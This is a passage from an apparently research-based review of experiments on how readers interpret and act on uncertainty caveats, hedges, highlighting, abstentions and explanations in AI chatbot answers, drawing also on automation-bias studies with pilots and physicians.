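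Most interview participants preferred the longer notice, but six said that people would probably skip it, as they do with cookie banners. Fifteen suggested a short notice that opens into a longer one, though readers would still have to see the short version and care enough to click.

### Marking the answer, the steps or the words

A specific caveat can apply to a whole answer, one step in its reasoning or a single word. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared how people acted after seeing caveats at each of these levels. The 192 participants were Americans, nearly all with a degree and none with a medical job. They each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, reading an AI answer to each question first. Half of the AI answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open links in the AI answer or search Google.

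The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. The first group saw no information about uncertainty. The second saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that connected the AI's main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw words shaded in red, with darker red for greater uncertainty, and could move a slider to hide the fainter marks.

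| Display | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Shading the words made people agree with the AI about six percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the gains and losses cancelled out. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, the same changes would have led to nearly four more good decisions per 100 questions. That gain would have come from trusting a fairly reliable AI more, since the shading did not help people tell its errors from its correct answers.

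Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people. A reader who sees three red words in a paragraph may conclude that the rest is safe, much as people in the headline experiments trusted false headlines more when other headlines had warnings. Some participants called the shading an "attention guide" and others "visual noise". The result may also be due to chance. It was the only significant effect of word shading among about ten outcomes, and in Bo and colleagues' study, coloured words seemed to make people follow less advice, both good and bad.

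The diagram led people to check less. Those who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group shown no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The two groups agreed with the AI about equally often. One participant explained that checking seemed unnecessary because the tool appeared to "summarize all key information".

Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking the answer elsewhere. A more favourable reading of their search figures is that the diagram may have saved people mainly from checking answers that were already right. People who saw the diagram searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. People who saw no uncertainty information searched on about a third of questions, with no significant difference between right and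 wrong answers.

The figures for link clicks are harder to trust. For the diagram group, the researchers report 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. There were four questions of each kind, so those figures can't average to the overall 31.8%. The size of the drop in checking is therefore uncertain, but the drop is probably real, because web searches fell too and people in this group more often said they had relied on the AI's answer.

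The single percentage had less effect on behaviour. It lowered people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 4.09 out of 5, while the diagram lowered it to 3.96. Lower confidence was reasonable on such hard questions, but it did not lead to better answers. One participant who searched the web carefully and felt very confident got only half the questions right, no better than guessing.

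We can't tell from the experiment which level of detail is best, because the displays also differed in other ways. The AI itself stated the percentage for the whole answer. For the diagram, it scored each argument and the researchers adjusted the scores. The red shading came from the probabilities with which the AI had generated its words. A bar, a diagram and a page of shaded text also look very different. Villavicencio and colleagues defend using different methods on the grounds that each level needs its own in practice, and they checked that the displays didn't obviously contradict one another. But people may have checked less with the diagram because it organized the argument clearly, and a diagram without percentages might have had the same effect.

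### Highlighting doubtful passages or hiding them

In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), participants preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase by its estimated factual accuracy, and they found the answer easier to check than with plain text. Colouring every phrase also prevents readers from mistaking an unmarked phrase for a verified one. But making an answer feel easier to check doesn't necessarily help people judge it correctly.

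In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) measured those judgements and also tried hiding the doubtful passages. They asked 148 colleagues at IBM to read four AI-written biographies each of obscure people. In the original biographies, 43% of the factual claims were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open a Wikipedia link to check.

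Some people read the original text, some saw the false passages highlighted in orange, and some saw the true ones highlighted in blue. In a fourth version, the researchers replaced each false passage with "[..]", and in a fifth they made it too vague to be false. For example, moving "to Paris in 1950" became moving "to another country in the 1950s".

| Version of the biography | Judged the statement correctly | Opened the link | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
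|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| False passages highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| True passages highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| False passages removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| False passages made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

People judged statements significantly more accurately when the false passages were removed or made vague than when they were highlighted. Neither removing the passages nor making them vague was significantly better than the original text on this measure, though both led to higher trust. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

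The poor result for highlighting is surprising because the marks were accurate. Human annotators had already labelled every fact as true or false, so a reader who rejected the orange statements and accepted the rest would have got almost everything right. Perhaps people took orange to mean "uncertain" and guessed. People who saw the highlighting also opened the Wikipedia link less often than any other group. That difference was not significant, but if it is real, the highlighting discouraged people from opening the page that would have shown them whether the statements were true.

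Removing false passages helped by improving the answer itself. The vague version contained no caveat, so readers could not tell that the AI had originally given a precise but false detail. That is fine when the false details are known, as they were to Do and Geyer. A chatbot has to estimate which details are false, and will sometimes remove a true passage and leave a false one.

Such estimates can be rough. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that makes a model highlight the facts its answer relies on. Because highlights may make wrong answers more convincing, the researchers had a second model rate its confidence in each highlighted passage. It gave low confidence to 13.8% of the passages in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones. The likelihood ratio is 2.3, compared with 6 for the specific caveat in the earlier example of 100 answers. If a chatbot removed every low-confidence passage,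 86% of the passages in wrong answers would remain. Some of those would be true, since a wrong answer can contain correct facts, but the reader would no longer see any sign of doubt.

### A short list for a long answer

A long answer may contain more doubtful passages than anyone has time to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to help people choose which to check. They asked 18 people aged 18 to 26 to imagine preparing an AI-written text for a teammate. Each person could check only five passages, and did the task twice with different texts.

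One version labeled the estimated support for every sentence as low, medium or high. The other, a tool called U-Lens, picked out particular details and claims and listed them in order of priority, each with an explanation of what might be wrong and a suggested way to check it.

People used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages without errors when they had sentence labels, but only 0.13 when they had U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in about 22 minutes instead of 29 and found the task less demanding. One participant said the labels made it hard to pick five candidates, while U-Lens broke a sentence down and showed which part needed checking.

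Choosing better passages to check did not clearly help people judge them correctly. People judged 72.5% of the checked passages correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that was not significant in this small study. Almost every passage people checked with U-Lens contained a real error, yet they still misjudged more than a quarter of them. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, the tool improved attempted verification more than successful verification.

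U-Lens changed several things at once, so its advantage may come from the ranking, the explanations, the smaller targets or all of them together. One AI model both supplied training labels for the tool's estimates and helped the researchers identify errors in the test texts. A researcher checked those errors by hand, but this overlap could still have made the tool look more accurate than it was. The task required everyone to make five checks, while a person reading an ordinary chatbot answer may ignore the list and make none.

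Six participants worried that following the list could break up their reading or narrow their attention. One said they "did not read the unmarked content very carefully". A short list therefore has the same weakness as labels on only some headlines. A good list saves effort, but readers may miss any error the tool leaves out.

### Choosing a design on this evidence

Designers have good reason to put a caveat where people are already reading, near the start of the answer or beside the claim it concerns. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, from eye tracking on search pages and older research on product labels. Bold type and bubbles may also help people notice a caveat. There is little evidence that extra prominence makes people take a caveat more seriously once they have had time to see it.

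The evidence that any design improves decisions is weaker. Removing false passages or making them vague led to better judgements than highlighting them, but only with almost perfect knowledge of which passages were false. A ranked list with reasons helped people choose what to check, which is useful when time is short. Red shading on individual words has the least support, because it made people more trusting in one experiment and more cautious in another, without making them more accurate in either.

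For the man with the sore back, the most promising design would put the caveat about kidney trouble right beside the statement that ibuprofen is fine, and suggest asking the pharmacist about it. He would then know which part of the answer to check and how. He couldn't learn either from a label like "Confidence: 70%", even if it were in large red type.

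## Which words, and how many, make a reader doubt an answer?

A reader who notices a caveat still has to work out how much doubt it expresses. "Probably", "I think" and "I'm not sure" all leave room for error, but readers attach different odds to each, and two readers may interpret the same phrase differently. People also tend to trust a long explanation more than a short one.

### Turning words into odds

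Readers had trouble interpreting expressions of uncertainty long before chatbots existed. In 1951, American intelligence analysts used the phrase "serious possibility" in an estimate of Soviet intentions towards Yugoslavia. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA's Sherman Kent recalls that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the analysts had in mind. The chairman and his staff had read the estimate closely but could not work out the odds from that phrase.

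Kent wanted analysts to settle on a few phrases for expressing odds and use them consistently. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* suggests which ones might work. It lists the odds that analysts and policy readers most often gave for each phrase, and the share who agreed to within ten points.

| Phrase | Most common odds, analysts | Most common odds, policy readers | Analysts who agreed | Policy readers who agreed |
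|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 90% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| Better than even chance | 60% | 60% | 78% | 87% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 20% | 80% | 79% |
| Might | 50% | 50% | 66% | 59% |
| Believe | 70% | 70% | 55% | 54% |
| Possibly | 50% | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 70% | 49% | 55% |

People largely agreed on what "highly likely" and "unlikely" mean, but only about half agreed on "believe" and "possibly", the sort of words a chatbot uses to soften an answer. In 1982, Beyth-Marom found that people agree even less on what such words mean in a real forecast than in isolation.

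Readers often misinterpret probability terms even when those terms have been defined. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, gives each of its terms a numerical meaning. "Virtually certain", for example, means a likelihood of more than 99%. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested these terms on people in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. About 10,000 people took part, and only 27% read the terms as the IPCC intended, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. People tended to guess too low for high-probability terms and too high for low-probability ones.

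When people also saw the numbers, the share who read the terms correctly rose to 40%. That is a useful gain for a few extra characters, but most people still misread the terms even with the definitions beside them. Budescu (2016) later suggested that the IPCC let authors give a narrower range when the evidence allowed it, such as "Likely (65%-75%)". A chatbot could do the same, though the number would help only if it matched how often such answers are right.

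### How often people rely on each phrase

Readers can guess the odds a word implies without acting on that guess. *Relying on the Unreliable* used a trivia game in which players saw a phrase from an AI and chose whether to rely on it.

| Phrase | How often players relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
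| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are rough. They are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance. But the broad pattern is clear. Players almost never relied on an answer that began with "I'm not sure", whatever adverb came with it, while "most likely" put them off no more than "I am sure" did. Mild wording like "most likely" may explain why Denecke and Gabarron found almost no effect of tentative tone.

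The strength of these phrases also varies. In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 50 people play a similar game with two AI agents. For each geography question, players saw only the opening words of an agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", and not the answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up, which scored nothing.

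Both agents used the same moderately confident phrases in 20 of their 30 replies. In the remaining ten, one agent sounded highly confident and the other unsure. Players relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time when they came from the confident agent and 57.4% when they came from the unsure one. They seem to have judged each phrase against how confident the agent usually sounded.

Zhou and colleagues report a difference of up to 20% for a single phrase, "I'm pretty sure it's". If each player saw each of the 20 phrases once from each agent, there were only about 50 judgements per phrase and agent. With so few, chance could easily have turned a smaller average effect into a gap that large for one phrase out of 20. The average is also less certain than the paper's very small p-value implies. With about 1,000 judgements per agent, chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more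 about one time in 40.

The subject of the question also mattered. Players relied on moderate phrases about 59% of the time for questions on mathematics and abstract algebra, compared with 50% for law, perhaps because people expect any computer to be good at math. A warm greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" had a smaller effect, raising reliance by about 1.7% on average.

Developers face an awkward choice because an agent's usual confidence affects how readers interpret its hedges. If a chatbot rarely hedges, each mild hedge sounds more serious, but more wrong answers go unmarked. If it hedges often, readers may take "I'm pretty sure" as a good sign. They may also stop using it. 74% of players were willing to work with the confident agent again, compared with about 40% for the unsure one.

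### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

People who see only an opening phrase have nothing else to judge by. A real chatbot follows "I'm not sure" with an answer, reasons and links, any of which might outweigh the hedge. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), one of the best experiments on the subject, tested hedges in complete answers.

The researchers asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of those answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge in a random half of the answers. One group's hedges were in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other's were impersonal, such as "It's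 not clear, but it seems like". Everyone could open links or search the web.

| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Own accuracy | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

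The first-person hedge ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement and confidence and raised accuracy by about nine points. The impersonal hedge ("It's not clear") moved all three measures in the same direction, but not significantly. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedges directly, they found no significant difference in agreement, confidence or accuracy, so the results don't show that only the first-person hedge works. The only clear difference was in willingness to use the AI, which fell only with the first-person hedge.

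The two phrases may have different effects because readers attribute the uncertainty to different causes. When the researchers asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of people who saw the first-person hedge blamed the AI's own limits, compared with 7.4% of those who saw the impersonal one. People who saw the impersonal hedge more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. Readers who think nobody knows the answer may consider the AI's guess as good as any other.

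A hedge can also make people reject right answers. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without a hedge, treating the AI's right and wrong answers separately.

| | Right answers accepted, no hedge | Right answers accepted, hedge | Wrong answers rejected, no hedge | Wrong answers rejected, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
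| "It's not clear, but" | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

The first-person hedge lowered readers' accuracy by 3 points when the answer was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the answer was wrong. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, this hedge is worthwhile when an answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong, since 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4) is about 0.26. The impersonal hedge lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on right answers and raised it by 15.2 on wrong ones, so its threshold is about 43%. These estimates are too noisy for setting a chatbot's hedging threshold, but they show why a developer shouldn't hedge an answer that is 95% likely to be right, at least when accepting a wrong answer is no worse than rejecting a right one.

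In the earlier example of 100 answers, the chatbot hedged 15 wrong answers and 10 right ones. At the rates in this experiment, either hedge would lead to about one extra good decision per 100 answers. A reader who rejected every hedged answer would gain five. People lose most of that benefit because they still accept about half of the hedged wrong answers.

Within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on hedged answers, yet the first-person hedge improved overall accuracy more. The second table also helps explain why. People who sometimes saw "I'm not sure" were warier even of answers without it, rejecting 43.6% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. So the first-person hedge seems to have worked partly as a reminder that this AI makes mistakes. There was no sign of the implied truth effect that warnings on news headlines produced.

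Hedges also led people to verify some answers. People who saw the first-person hedge said they had done their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. With the impersonal hedge, people spent about 23 seconds longer on hedged answers. Neither hedge clearly increased clicks on the links beside the answer.

Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to real chatbots. The AI was wrong half the time, so anything that made people doubt it was likely to help them, and people without AI did best. But the researchers placed the hedges at random, so readers couldn't use them to judge whether an answer was wrong. If a chatbot hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong, people might learn to take its hedges more seriously.

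### What the model knows and what the reader thinks it knows

A hedge could be informative if it reflected the chatbot's confidence. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, and researchers can treat the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. Readers normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information about the model's confidence is lost when people rely on the text.

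They showed people answers from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared the readers' confidence with the models' own confidence in two ways.

The calibration gap is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence match actual accuracy. To measure this, the researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated:

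calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

If readers are 90% confident in a group of answers and only 60% of those answers are right, the error for that group is 0.30, where 0 is perfect. The calibration gap is the readers' error minus the model's.

The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. A reader who is 90% confident in every answer scores 0.5, even if 90% of the answers are right.

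| | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, phrases matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

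Readers who saw ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. Readers were also heavily overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in certainty raised readers' confidence, for every model and both types of question. The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's confidence, so they afterwards simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence. They kept only the judgements in which the phrase fit, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. Both gaps narrowed, and for GPT-3.5 the discrimination gap fell from 0.16 to 0.06.

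Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs for low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data they used to measure the improvement, which makes it look larger than it would be in use. Across the many cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the average discrimination score was 0.649, lower than the best result of 0.694 but above the 0.589 for ordinary explanations. Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that consistently matched its phrases to its confidence, so the simulation can't show whether people would learn to trust one.

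When the phrases matched the model's confidence, people judged the AI better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They rarely knew enough to do better than the AI. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

### Longer answers, more confident readers

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. For the multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short version 34. A third version had no explanation, only a sentence of about nine words such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

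People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the sentence about confidence. A chatbot that hedges and then writes four fluent paragraphs may therefore restore much of the confidence that the hedge removed.

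The explanations differed in content as well as length. To produce the unsure versions, the researchers told the model to explain why it was not sure, even if it had given its answer a high probability, so it had to find reasons for doubt. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, which means they move at the same velocity. In the short unsure version, GPT-3.5 suggested that their velocities might differ, and then gave another option as the correct answer. Long unsure explanations often contained extra doubts as well as extra facts, so the caveat was longer too.

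Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues varied the amount of evidence more directly in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025). They asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI response, and rate them again. Low-detail responses had one key fact and one citation, while high-detail responses had at least two of each and at least two statistics. The responses also varied in tone. Each one hedged, made a plain statement, or added an assertion such as "undoubtedly".

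On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an assertive one. Hedging thus reduced the response's influence by about a third compared with a plain statement. People were also significantly more likely to change sides after a plain response than after a hedged one, but the difference between assertive and hedged responses was not significant. Evidently, leaving out the hedge can make a chatbot more persuasive even if it doesn't sound boastful.

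More detail also moved people further, but the size of that effect is unclear because the paper gives the same average, 11.6 points, for both levels of detail. The averages for the three tones imply an overall average of about 13.1, so if 11.6 is correct for low detail, the average for high detail should be roughly 14.7. Adding detail would then have a smaller effect than removing a hedge.

Wu and colleagues found no significant interaction between detail and tone, so there was no clear sign that a hedge has less effect in a more detailed response. But a response with two facts and two statistics is much shorter than many chatbot answers, and a single hedge might be easier to overlook in one of those.

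The AI was always right about the factual claims, so the hedge kept some people from correcting a mistaken belief. It even seemed to push some people away from the AI's position, which happened after 22.7% of hedged responses and 17.6% of plain ones. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference, because people misread which side the AI was on about as often with a hedge as without one.

### When the chatbot declines to answer

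Abstaining is the most cautious thing a chatbot can do. It prevents overreliance on that answer, but people dislike it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 Americans rate an AI's replies to 18 general questions. Some replies were right and some contained deliberate falsehoods. For four of the five groups, the AI also abstained on two or four questions.

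People were most satisfied with the right answers, less satisfied with the false ones, and least satisfied when the AI declined to answer. They rated the false answers as clearly less accurate than the right ones, so they had not simply mistaken them for true. Apparently people would rather have a doubtful answer than none. Satisfaction ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for guessing, as raters' dislike of hedges does during training.

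When the AI said only "I'm unable to answer that question," the response scored about 1.2 out of 5. Some groups also saw a brief reason, either that the AI had found too little information or that the information conflicted. Adding a reason raised the score to 1.9 when the AI abstained on two questions, but only to 1.4 when it abstained on four, and the smaller increase was not significant. People may be less willing to accept a reason after the first time they see it.

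People rated the accuracy of the answers the AI did give about the same whether or not it ever abstained, and seeing it abstain did not help them separate true answers from false ones. Abstaining had the advantage of not creating false confidence in the other answers, but readers also gave the AI no credit for being selective.

People who strongly dislike uncertainty reacted differently. They preferred an AI that always answered, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, and they saw less difference in accuracy between true and false answers. Users who most want a definite answer may therefore be among the most easily misled by a false one.

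Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction and perceived accuracy, not what people did next. Their results don't show whether, after an abstention, the man with the sore back would ring the pharmacist, which would be the best outcome, or ask other chatbots until one gave him a clear yes.

### How long should the caveat be?

The studies on length have mostly varied the length of the answer rather than the length of the caveat. A short caveat like "I'm not sure" can come before a nine-word answer or a 115-word one, and a long list of warnings can accompany a single sentence of advice. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident, but that doesn't mean a longer caveat would do so.

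Nahar and colleagues came closest to testing caveat length in a chatbot's reply when they added a reason to some abstentions. The reason lengthened the abstention from six words to between 11 and 13, but it also gave readers new information, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of length alone. The trickle-down experiments, which compared a short notice with a longer passage, have the same problem.

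None of these studies tested length by attaching the same warning to the same answer in, say, a 10-word and a 40-word version. In research on product labels, a superfluous opening statement reduced compliance, which is one reason to expect the shorter version to work better. *Relying on the Unreliable* gives a weaker hint in the same direction. Players relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time, so longer versions could hardly have reduced reliance further.

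A longer hedge may still be worthwhile if it specifies what is in doubt. The hedges in these experiments applied to the whole answer, so readers could only trust all of it less. "I'm not sure this holds if you have kidney trouble" is about three times as long as "I'm not sure", but it gives readers with healthy kidneys a reason to follow the advice and those with kidney disease a reason to ask someone. If readers apply that condition to themselves, the longer hedge could prevent harm without making everyone else reject a correct answer.

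## Why do people follow an answer after seeing a warning?

Readers often understand a caveat and follow the answer anyway. In the experiment on "I'm not sure", people still accepted about half of the wrong answers that opened with that hedge. Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists began studying it in the 1990s, mostly in cockpits, where computers had started to detect faults and give pilots instructions for handling them.

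### A computer that everyone knew could fail

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, published the best-known experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a landmark. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. The researchers told those students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

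The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It did not announce six of them, and students with the aid missed 41% of these (errors of omission), while students without it missed 3%. On the other six, the aid gave a direction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students with the aid followed 65% of these wrong directions (errors of commission).

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
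|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong direction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka doesn't report how the unaided students did on the events in the third row, but judging from the totals, they got nearly all of them right. With the aid, students lost about six correct responses and gained about 11, so they did better overall. A student who obeyed every direction and ignored the gauges would have scored 88. By also checking the gauges, the aided students scored less than one point above that, so they had little reason to check more.

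After the warning, 37 of the 40 students with the aid remembered that it was fallible. The students still followed its mistakes, even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought about 82% of its directions were right, when the true figure was 94%.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and landmarks made more errors of commission (correlation 0.66). The more often students thought it gave bad directions, the fewer of these errors they made (−0.44), although Skitka's text describes this link as the reverse. She asked these questions after the flights, so some students may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves. In an interview with Aviation Today (2000), she said people like to take short cuts. The article also describes people slacking off when they share a job, even with a computer, and treating computers as authorities.

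Professional pilots did no better in a related study that Aviation Today describes. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet nearly all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards, they said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

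### What instructions and training changed

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether better preparation would help. She recruited 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. She told some that they could check the aid's directions against the gauges and others that they had to. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the students in each group saw the word "Verify" with every direction.

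Students told they could check followed 3.84 of the six wrong directions on average, and those told they must check followed 3.31. Those taught about the two errors followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. None of the training reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Having a partner did not significantly affect either kind of error.

The "Verify" prompt, a general notice with much the same message as ChatGPT's "Check important info," also had no effect. Checking took only a glance at another part of the screen, so the effort of finding a source can't explain why the prompt didn't work.

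The order to check may have helped a little, but with only 32 individuals or pairs in each training group, a difference of half an error could easily be chance. The lesson about errors helped more, perhaps because it described the mistakes the students themselves were likely to make. Students who had that lesson still obeyed 43% of the wrong directions.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the field in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Skitka's result if "prevent" means "eliminate". They attribute the bias largely to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks give the least attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling, and the problem appears mainly when other tasks compete for their attention.

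In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to watch for failures in an automated engine monitor while doing two other flight tasks. Participants caught about a third of the failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. They caught nearly all of them when monitoring was their only task.

This account also explains why experts aren't immune. An expert is more likely to recognize an error, but only after looking for it, and people who use a reliable machine for years learn not to look. Parasuraman and Manzey also describe people who called up the right data but didn't take it in, and so followed the wrong advice.

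### Trained doctors and flawed advice

Chatbot advice has a similar effect on doctors, according to a randomized trial in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

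| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Both differences were statistically significant, and both average in three cases with unaltered advice. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, physicians with flawed advice got the top diagnosis right in only about 62% of the altered cases. They could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician.

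The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so we can't tell how much of the gap is harm from wrong advice and how much is help that the other group got from right advice. If unaided physicians would also have scored 73%, the flawed advice did no net harm. The trial does show that 20 hours of training, a much stronger warning than any footer, did not enable physicians to discard the errors and keep the rest of the advice.

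### Explanations make an answer feel finished

Chatbots rarely answer without giving reasons, and those reasons make readers less inclined to ask for more. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight hard factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but had agreed not to search the web.

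| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

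Answers feel more complete with an explanation, judging by people's follow-up questions. When Theta gave a right answer without an explanation or sources, 71% of people wrote a question they would like to ask next, compared with 28% when it added an explanation and 13% when it added both. For wrong answers, the figures were 65%, 28% and 26%, so an explanation alone reduced follow-up questions by about as much when the answer was wrong.

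The best format depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, where half the answers were wrong, people did best with sources alone, getting 52.6% of questions right compared with 51.5% for sources plus explanation. At the acceptance rates in the table, adding the explanation would help people get more questions right if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. So removing explanations from a good modern chatbot would probably make readers' decisions worse overall, even though it would reduce overreliance.

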